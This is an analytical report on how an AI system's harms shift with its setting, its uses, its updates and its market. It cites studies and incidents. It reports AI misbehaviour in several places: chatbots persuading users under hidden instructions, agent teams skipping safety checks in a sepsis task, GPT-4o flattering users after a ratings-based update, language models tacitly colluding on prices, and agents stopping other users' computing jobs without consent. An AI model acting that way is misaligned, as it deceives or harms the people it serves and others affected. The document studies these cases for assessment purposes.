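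The open and covert chatbots had different instructions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the setting. A side experiment earlier in the study comes closer. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar hidden instructions to present social media favourably. The effect was about five times as large as that of the covert arguments about basic income. The topics and survey questions were different, so the ratio is only approximate, but it suggests that a hidden instruction has a much larger effect when users are already discussing the relevant subject.

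Persuasion was probably easier in the study than it would normally be, because few people have firm views on basic income and the participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. On the other hand, a company could train a model to be more persuasive or tell it to argue harder, although users might notice. Even the restrained version made people rate the chatbot as more biased and less worth recommending. Velez and colleagues also warn that a small effect could still decide a close election. The 21 points describe the effect of one persuasive conversation, so to estimate the risk, an assessor still has to find out how many such conversations there will be.

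### Agents working in teams

An AI system's setting can include other AI systems. Some deployers divide a large job among several agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. But developers usually test an agent's safety with one user and no other agents.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming job either to one agent or to a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, one agent managed and the other eight each wrote part of the program. The program had to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, catching at least 95% of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less per patient. The researchers chose these numbers so that no program could meet both targets.

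With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on another task.

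Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data and less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The same behaviour appeared in the news task but explained the gap less well.

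How the team was organised also affected the result. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. The experiments used only Claude models and forced a choice between safety and cost, so they show how teams made that choice, not how often teams would do harm in ordinary work. But they also show that a deployer can change the safety of the result by dividing the work differently, without changing the model.

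### What carries over to a new setting

Some findings from one setting are useful in others. If a red team gets a chatbot to write working malware, the same version with the same safeguards can write it for other people too. An explanation of a fault can also be useful elsewhere; for example, any hospital that buys a sepsis model should ask whether its developer defined sepsis by what clinicians did. Comparisons may apply more widely than exact scores. The second version of Epic's model did better than the first at all four health systems, though the size of the improvement varied.

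Error rates carry over to new settings much less reliably, even when the assessor adjusts them sensibly. Suppose an assessor had tried to predict the model's results at MetroHealth from those at Michigan, where it caught 60% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for 17% of other patients. The assessor would allow for sepsis being rarer at MetroHealth, where it affected 1.8% of patients. Out of 100,000 patients, 1,800 would have sepsis, and the model would catch 1,080 of them but raise about 16,700 false alarms. Only 6% of the flagged patients would have sepsis. The actual figure was 20%, because the false-alarm rate at MetroHealth was 4%. The assessor would have adjusted for how common sepsis was but wrongly assumed that the false-alarm rate would be the same at both hospitals.

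Equipment can make a similar difference. Mirugwe describes software that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. It caught 87% of cases in its validation, but only 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India. In some of the clinics' results, it correctly cleared as few as 14% of people without the disease. This was partly because the clinics' cameras, which work without pupil-widening drops, took poorer pictures than those used for the validation.

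The new setting also needs people who can act on the output. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public school system. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs, and the other analyses their speech for signs of early learning problems. Both were technically promising, but neither had moved beyond limited use. The first project had an early model within two months, but needed more than six months to arrange data collection at additional schools. For the second, reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, protection against stigma, and a formal way to refer children for help. Without referrals, even a correct score could label a child without getting them any support.

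Legara and colleagues propose that an institution check five things before it introduces a system:

- whether the system fits its procedures and staff training
- whether it has suitable data
- whether qualified people can review and overrule the output
- whether it can pay for maintenance after the pilot
- whether the law allows the planned use

They argue that these questions apply across institutions but that each has to find its own answers. Their evidence is two of their own projects, which show that such obstacles occur but not how common they are.

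A local check also depends on the deployer knowing what the system contains. For *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) interviewed five people who deal with AI risks at work. One of them, a car security expert, had met safety engineers who approved a braking system believing it contained no machine learning. In fact, machine learning processed the signals from all of its roughly 20 sensors.

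Even a deployer that knows its system may have too few cases to measure the error rates well. A hospital needs about 370 sepsis cases to estimate, within 5 percentage points, the share that a model catches, if the true share is near 60%. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 cases in a little over a year, so it could collect enough in less than three months. A hospital with a twentieth as many cases would need about four years, which is how long Epic took to release a second version of its model.

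## How uses and the system itself change after release

A small hospital that takes four years to measure its sepsis model's error rate may finish just as the supplier replaces the model. An assessment can also go out of date when people start using the software for something else, even if the software itself hasn't changed. Grunwald expected both problems. Chatbots are a good test of how far he was right, because their providers have published a good deal about how people use them and how the products have changed.

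### What people do with ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", a label that barely specifies an intended purpose. More than a million people registered within five days. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues studied later use by having a language model classify about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and no human read the messages.

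The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled in that time, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew faster, from 238 million to 1.9 billion.

The shift came mainly from existing users changing what they did, rather than from different kinds of people signing up. Users who had joined at the same time also sent more messages over time. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this partly to better models and partly to "users slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities". So even a provider that knew exactly what its first users were doing could have been wrong about what those same people would be doing a year later.

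A change in the mix of uses can raise the failure rate of an unchanged model. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing tasks fell from 36% of messages to 24%, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 1% of writing tasks and 5% of answers to factual questions. These two uses would have produced about 1.1 mistakes per 100 messages in July 2024 and 1.4 in July 2025, an increase of roughly a third.

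The work-related share of ChatGPT use continued to decline steadily up to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). Part of the decline may come from what OpenAI counts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which now runs to September 2026, covers accounts that individuals manage but not company accounts or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. If a programmer moves from the chat window to Codex, the work share of chat messages falls even though she may be using AI for work more than before.

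### Emotional support and companionship

The use of chatbots for emotional support grew without much planning by the main providers. Anthropic says in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) that it did not design its chatbot Claude for this, but it found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations were personal exchanges in which people wanted things such as relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called the report Anthropic's first formal acknowledgement of the use.

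The figures for ChatGPT are similar. Chatterji and colleagues classed 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play. If the 1.9% share held in June 2025, when users sent 2.6 billion messages a day, it amounted to about 50 million a day.

Emotional and social use of AI looks far more common in surveys. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 82% said they had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts significant emotional or social use at 27% among American adults who use the internet.

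The surveys and the usage studies can both be right, because the surveys count people and the usage studies count messages or conversations. Suppose a third of a chatbot's users turn to it for company, but in only one in 17 of their messages. If all users send the same number of messages, those messages make up about 2% of the total. The usage studies also leave out the 15- to 17-year-olds in the Gallup survey, because Claude is open only to adults and Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18.

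Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the usage data. The ranking was based on examples collected by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and Chatterji and colleagues think this sample was unrepresentative. They are probably right, since people are more likely to post about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that corrected their punctuation.

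The count an assessor needs depends on the harm. For dangerous advice in a single answer, the number of messages matters most. Emotional dependence would build up in one person over months, so the assessor needs to know how many people use the chatbot this way and how heavily. Anthropic did not follow individual users, so it could not study dependence. It found that people's messages usually became slightly more positive during a conversation, but this doesn't show that they felt better the next day.

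The Gallup survey is also inconclusive. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gault notes that the researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Opinions of the AI companions varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

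People could imagine using AI for companionship before ChatGPT existed. Films had shown people falling in love with machines for decades, and companies were already selling companion apps. Assessors could therefore name the use, but they had no good way of knowing how many people would adopt it, or that they would do so with a general assistant.

A provider also can't find out how people will use a system just by asking why they signed up. Anthropic noticed that some long coaching or counselling conversations turned into companionship, which wasn't why the person had come.

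Knowing what people ask about can also change the estimated failure rate. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that, in a sample from about 639,000 users, roughly 6% of conversations sought guidance on what to do in the user's personal life. This is not evidence of growth since 2025, because the earlier study used different categories. An automatic grader checked the guidance conversations for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user too readily. It detected sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

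Relationship conversations made up only 12% of the guidance conversations but, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. An assessor who used the 9% average for a relationship-advice service would have underestimated the rate of sycophancy almost threefold. The study also found people asking about medicine doses and infant care, some because they could not reach or afford a professional. The symptom chatbot that people used for children's doses, a use nobody had tested, was an invented example, but real users ask general chatbots similar questions.

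### Sexualised images made with Grok

Harmful uses can spread much faster. On 29 December 2025, the social network X began letting users alter real photographs with Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, they could remove a person's clothes or put the person in a bikini or a sexual pose.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this count covered nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, covered eleven days and also counted images of men and children. It used AI to help classify 20,000 of about 4.6 million images, found that 12,995 were sexualised, and scaled this up to just over three million.

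With a sample of that size, chance would normally move the share by less than one percentage point. The definition of a sexualised image and the classifier's mistakes could change it much more. The estimate for children is less precise. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* gives it as 23,338, which corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

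The Center did not examine the users' requests or the original photographs, or determine whether the people shown had consented. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-written summary, calls all of the roughly three million images non-consensual, but the count does not support that claim. Still, even if a large majority of the images of adults had been consensual, there would be hundreds of thousands of non-consensual images.

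This misuse was easy to foresee, and foreseeability also matters in European law. Websites already held large collections of sexualised deepfakes, or realistic AI-generated images, and The New York Times found that Grok's output surpassed them within days. The difference was that a large social network offered its users the tool and published the results. This sharply increased the numbers of people and uses in the calculation of expected harm, while the kind of harm stayed the same.

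X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it. Further technical limits made it harder to undress people in photographs, but not until 14 January. By then, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations.

### How providers and others alter a system

The Grok images followed the launch of a new feature that made them possible. A new feature also changed how people used ChatGPT, though less harmfully. Requests to create or analyse images and other media rose from 2% of ChatGPT messages to just over 7% in a year, with a large spike in April 2025, after OpenAI released a new image generator.

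OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, among others. Between replacements, it also changes the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the system prompt (instructions that accompany every query). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A test result for "ChatGPT" is therefore of little use unless it gives the date and version tested.

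A chatbot with memory can behave differently for two people using the same version, because it carries information from their earlier conversations into new ones. A tester with a fresh account may see neither behaviour. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Other companies can change the system without changing the model. A deployer may build agent software around the model that lets it run programs, send messages and choose its next step based on the results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that modern AI systems rarely consist of one isolated model, and that failures can come from how the parts fit together.

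Suppose a model gets 1% of customers' bills wrong. If a clerk checks every bill and catches nine mistakes out of ten, one customer in 1,000 receives a wrong bill. If the deployer then lets an agent send the bills unchecked, one customer in 100 does. The harm is ten times as great, although the provider's test result is still correct, and the provider may not know that the deployer has removed the check.

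Some providers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. People can then train the model further, which can remove the refusals that the provider tested before release, and the provider can't withdraw the copies. But for a careful deployer, a downloaded model has an advantage over a chatbot that runs on the provider's servers, because it stays the same until the deployer changes it. A hospital, for example, can test the exact copy that it will use next year.

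An AI system's failure rate can change after release even if the model stays the same. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the data a system receives can shift and that people may change their behaviour in response to its outputs. If fraudsters work out which payments a bank's software blocks, they can switch to other kinds of payment, and the software will miss more fraud.

### Which systems learn while people use them

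Grunwald considered a more unusual kind of change, in which a system learns unwanted behaviour while in use. He suggested to acatech that developers might need to program guard rails for such learning into the system. How well this description fits a given system depends on what makes its weights change.

| System | What changes during use | What changes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender or spam filter that trains continuously | The weights and the stored data | Automatic training on users' latest behaviour |
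| Chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude | The conversation and any saved memory | An update from the provider |
| Downloaded model with open weights | The conversation and any saved memory | Further training by whoever has the copy |
| Medical software with a fixed model | The patients' data | An update from the manufacturer |

Grunwald's description fits continuously trained systems best. A video recommender can learn from the morning's clicks that angry videos keep people watching, and show more of them that afternoon, before anyone at the company has reviewed the change. Many companies instead retrain their recommenders and spam filters at intervals.

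Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot released on Twitter in 2016, is a common cautionary example. Microsoft built Tay to learn from its conversations, and withdrew it within about a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Vadlamani and colleagues use Tay as an example of an unintended use that appears after release. That may describe the case better than saying the system learned to be racist, because some of its worst posts repeated what users had told it to repeat, which requires no learning.

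A chatbot's behavior still adapts within a conversation, even when its weights are fixed. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others. A tester who sends only single questions would miss this effect. It normally ends with the conversation, unless a memory feature carries part of it into the next one.

Chatbots can still learn from their users, but more slowly. Providers use people's ratings and conversations to train later versions, so a thumbs-up today may slightly change the answers other users get in a few months. Unintended learning is therefore a risk for chatbots too. Unlike in Grunwald's account, a company has to decide to release the new version, which gives it a chance to test what the model has learned.

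Developers can also use what they learn after release to correct a fault. Anthropic studied how people pushed back on Claude in conversations about relationships and built artificial training scenarios from the patterns. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios, because many other things changed between the two models.

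### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the opposite experience when it gave users' ratings more influence over GPT-4o. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, the company scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used fresher data.

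Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably made the model agree with them even more.

OpenAI's account lists the checks that the update went through.

| Check before release | What happened |
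|---|---|
| Standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Results were generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | They did not stop the release |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

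The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating it had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in the trial because of that flattery. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but no more informative about sycophancy.

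Some expert testers worried about a change in tone and style that did not show up in the numbers, although sycophancy was not explicitly part of their testing. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its researchers were working on emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good numerical results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

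OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

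OpenAI said that the model had flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Because the user was pretending, the exchange shows that the model could give such an answer but not how many people received one, and OpenAI published no estimate of the harm.

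The harm a flattering model does depends on what people ask it. Flattery does little harm to someone who wants a spreadsheet formula, but if she asks whether to leave her husband or stop taking her medication, agreement may help her make a serious mistake. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how much people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Some users grew so attached to GPT-4o that they protested when OpenAI retired it.

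OpenAI changed the model while its users were changing what they asked it to do. A sycophancy test might have caught the change in the model, but to judge how serious a poor result was, OpenAI would also have needed to know how users' requests were changing.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when trials with users looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try certain versions early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not actively announced the April update because it expected the effects to be fairly small.

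All of this comes from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in presenting the failure as a lesson learned. But the account is unusually damaging to the company's release process, which makes the main facts more believable. OpenAI deserves some credit for withdrawing the update within days, which it could do because ChatGPT runs on its servers. If it had published the weights, people could have kept using the faulty version indefinitely.

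### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Repeating the whole assessment after every change would be safest, but a provider that makes many small adjustments would never finish. Letting providers reassess only after changes they consider major is risky because they can misjudge a change, as OpenAI did when it expected its April update to be subtle.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a compromise. Normally, a manufacturer needs the agency's permission again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead ask in advance for permission to make certain later changes. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan, and its guidance of December 2024 explains what a plan for AI software should contain:

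- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, with the results that a new version must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, both separately and together

The manufacturer of the skin clinic's system for sorting photographs of moles might ask to retrain the model every six months on new photographs with biopsy results. The protocol could require each new version to find at least 95% of the cancers in a separate set of photographs, with no serious decline for any skin colour. Only versions that pass can go into use, and they don't need another application.

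This plan would not cover letting patients send in phone pictures from home. The cameras, the lighting and the people choosing which moles to photograph would all be different, so the old test results might not apply.

The FDA's approach can cover changes that software makes automatically as well as those that engineers make by hand. The manufacturer has to define what the system may learn and how to check the result, which is close to the guard rails for learning that Grunwald wanted. Assessing the planned changes together is also sensible, because changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial seem to have caused trouble in combination.

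Small changes can also add up, as Crabtree and colleagues learned in their interviews. Suppose the mole system finds 95% of cancers, and a rule allows each update to lower that rate by up to half a percentage point. After ten updates, the system might find only 90% of cancers and miss twice as many as it did at first, even though every update followed the rule. A fixed minimum of 95%, or a comparison with the version the FDA originally assessed, would prevent this.

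Advance plans suit the mole system because it has one job and biopsies eventually show whether its answers were right. A general chatbot has many jobs, and there is no comparable way to check whether, for example, its relationship advice was good. Its provider could still refuse to release any version that exceeds a maximum sycophancy rate for relationship advice on a fixed set of test conversations. But a list of such limits would cover only the uses and faults that the provider had already thought of.

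The plans also apply when the manufacturer changes the product, whereas ChatGPT's users moved towards personal advice independently of any update. A provider would also need to reassess the system when its use changes, such as after a marked rise in questions about children's medicine, even if the model had stayed the same. It can do this only if it monitors how people use the system.

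## How the market changes the harm

A provider that monitors its own product can notice when people start using it differently, but much of the harm depends on what other companies do. Rivals cut prices, release similar products or buy the same model, and the provider usually learns of these changes at the same time as everyone else.

Heesen and colleagues take some account of the market in their criticality rating. They rate a monopolist's system as more critical and, other things being equal, see less need for regulation where suppliers compete for users. They also note that this criterion lies outside the system, so a provider can't build competition into it the way it can build in an off switch.

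The criterion makes sense for someone who wants to avoid a bad product. It is less useful for estimating total harm, because competition also makes products cheaper and pressures companies to release them sooner.

### Prices and the number of users

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

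Other estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold for a second. Compounded over two years, the slowest of these rates cuts the price of a capability to about a tenth, and the fastest cuts it to a millionth.

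Suppose the provider of the symptom chatbot expects a million consultations a year and spends 5 cents on each, or $50,000 in total. If costs fall 13-fold, the same budget pays for 13 million consultations. If people used all of them and nothing else changed, the expected harms would rise from 500 to 6,500 a year.

However, use doesn't have to grow as fast as costs fall. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI gave a figure of 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Weekly users therefore grew by up to 50% in about a year, far less than 13-fold. Many people were already using ChatGPT free of charge, so a fall in OpenAI's costs gave them no reason to ask 13 times as many questions.

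The number of people who use ChatGPT each week has grown twelvefold since 2023. If one in a million of them came to serious harm each week, 100 people a week would have been harmed in 2023 and 1,200 in September 2026. To keep the number at 100, OpenAI would have had to make ChatGPT twelve times safer per user.

Falling costs probably matter more for software that calls a model automatically. At 30 cents a document, an insurance company would pay $300,000 to have a model read a million claims, so it might use the model only for disputed ones. At 0.04 cents a document, it would pay $400 and could have the model read every claim. Someone who assessed the system at the higher price would have had little reason to consider the risks of having it read every claim.

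### Pricing software at German petrol stations

More users usually mean more of the same harm, but some harms appear only when competitors use AI too. The best-documented case is German petrol stations, where software that learns to set prices became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. They had unusually good price data because the stations must report every price change to the authorities.

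The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, list four signs:

- how often a station changed its price each day
- how fast it reacted to competitors
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

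The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Adopters might also have had better managers, who would have raised margins anyway. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, and its decision to do so should have little to do with the skill of one local manager.

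Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov estimate that margins rose by roughly 15% for adopters on average, and by almost 40% in markets where all stations adopted, compared with markets where none did.

In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) report results for towns with two stations. If only one station adopted algorithmic pricing, average margins did not change. If both did, margins rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, which is €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the abstract of a talk by Ershov, gives a lower estimate of 30% for markets with two or three stations.

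The likely reason is that the software responds quickly to price cuts. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. Suppose two stations charge €1.80 a litre, and one considers charging €1.78. If the other station's manager checks prices every evening, the cheaper station gains customers all day. If software matches the cut within minutes, the cheaper station earns two cents less on every litre and gains almost no customers. Both stations then do better by keeping prices high, even though nobody has agreed to do so.

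A test of one copy of the software could not have revealed this harm. The tester would have seen a program that responds quickly to the market, as its maker advertises. A trial at one of the two stations would have shown no change in margins. Even a trial at both might have ended too soon, because margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, according to the 2021 draft. Drivers paid more, though they did not use the software and probably did not know about it.

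An assessor would also have been wrong to count competition in a system's favour here. Drivers with a choice of stations paid more. At stations without a local competitor, average margins did not change significantly and the highest prices fell slightly.

*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review that covers a 2020 draft of the study, notes that the effects were significant only when the researchers used the brands' decisions to predict adoption. It was also unclear whether competing stations had bought the same software. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anti-competitively. But the main innocent explanation, better demand forecasting, should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, and those margins did not rise.

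A laboratory experiment gives some reason for doubt about other markets. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let participants choose whether to hand their pricing to an algorithm, and found only limited evidence that this led to collusion. Prices in the groups with algorithms declined in later rounds. The paper suggests that this result may be a lower bound, since firms would adopt such algorithms more readily if they thought them profitable.

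### Testing pricing systems against each other

Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them. An authority could then flag an algorithm that punishes every price cut to keep prices high. This is a sensible idea, but the result depends on which competitors the authority simulates.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language models run four competing firms for 200 rounds. The models were the cheapest from each of four providers. They could not communicate, and Lee told them to maximise long-run profit but did not mention coordination. Lee measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level.

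When all four firms used the same model, Claude reached 79%, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT showed no gain, but only because its prices rose above the level a monopolist would choose and drove customers away. A test that measured only profit would have made GPT look harmless, although its customers were offered some of the highest prices.

Mixed markets differed from the average of these results. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than their members' single-model markets, while markets that included Claude, which followed its rivals' prices down, were less collusive. Two firms running GPT were enough to stop any market from settling on stable prices.

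Four models can fill four places in 35 combinations, of which Lee tested 11. Ten models can fill them in 715, and an update to any model could change the results. An authority could test the most common combinations, but only if it knew which models firms were using. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend a census of pricing software at petrol stations.

### Shared errors

Firms that use the same model can also make the same mistakes without reacting to one another. For example, shared hiring software can keep an applicant out of her whole trade. Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10% of them. That makes 50,000 wrongful rejections, whether or not the employers share software. If the employers use five systems with unrelated errors, about one person is rejected by all five, but if they share one system that treats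 an applicant the same way every time, all five reject the same 10,000 people.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Employers want different things from applicants, so the same model may give them different answers. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors may still be related when employers buy from several suppliers.

AI agents can also do badly as a group because they choose alike, even if each choice is reasonable. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to complete eight jobs and divide their requests between resources. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, while in others each agent saw a different one. Both conditions used the same prompts, distributed differently among the groups.

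With OpenAI's model Sol, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when the agents had the same number and 7.25 when their numbers differed. Google's Gemini improved from 5.50 to 7.25. Yet the total number of requests for resource A hardly changed. For Sol, it was 160 out of 216 with the same number and 158 with different numbers. A tester who looked at the agents one at a time would have seen almost no difference between the two conditions. Different numbers did not help every model, since Claude Haiku chose A every time.

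### Separate agents for separate customers

In a market, the agents that share a resource often belong to different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. These agents had no common job, unlike those in the programming teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

In one of the four simulated settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their work. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could send each other messages and 7% if they could not. In larger teams, a smaller share of the agents did anything.

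Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient could get an appointment only if someone moved a routine one. The researchers counted a success when the urgent patient was booked in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment. When patient information arrived over several calls, a single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 93% of cases and separate agents in 57%. When each patient gave all the information in one call, the single agent succeeded in 97% and separate agents in 93%. The harm from separate agents therefore depended heavily on how the information arrived.

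In the computing task, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, so an assessor who looked only at the group's result might approve of the interference, even though the users whose jobs were stopped would probably object.

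One effective remedy the researchers found was to give every agent stricter instructions. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. A researcher can instruct all the agents in an experiment, but a provider in a market can instruct only its own, so the clinic or whoever else runs the shared resource may have to set the rules. Heesen and colleagues recommend that assessors treat a combination of AI systems as a new system and assess it separately, but the combination of agents booking at a clinic has no provider and changes with every patient who calls.

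### Marginal risk

Competitors also affect how much harm a release adds. Marginal risk is the harm a release causes beyond what people could already cause without it. Suppose criminals use a new chatbot for 400 frauds a year, but would have committed 350 of them with an older one. The new chatbot's marginal risk is 50 frauds a year. If a rival had released an equally capable chatbot the week before, the marginal risk might be close to zero, even though the new chatbot would be the same.

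In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to models with downloadable weights. They found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Estimating marginal risk requires estimating the harm that would have happened anyway, which is also uncertain. The experts who worked with Murray and colleagues on ransomware faced this problem when they had to judge how much AI would add to the attacks that would happen without it.

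The marginal risk of a closed model also depends on how soon people can download something similar. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the leading models. For open models of any size, Epoch AI has estimated an average lag of about three months. If a closed model enables 100 extra attacks a month until an equally capable open one appears, it adds 300 attacks with a lag of three months and 1,200 with a lag of twelve. The provider does not know at release how long the lag will be.

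Some developers think that a rival's behaviour can justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

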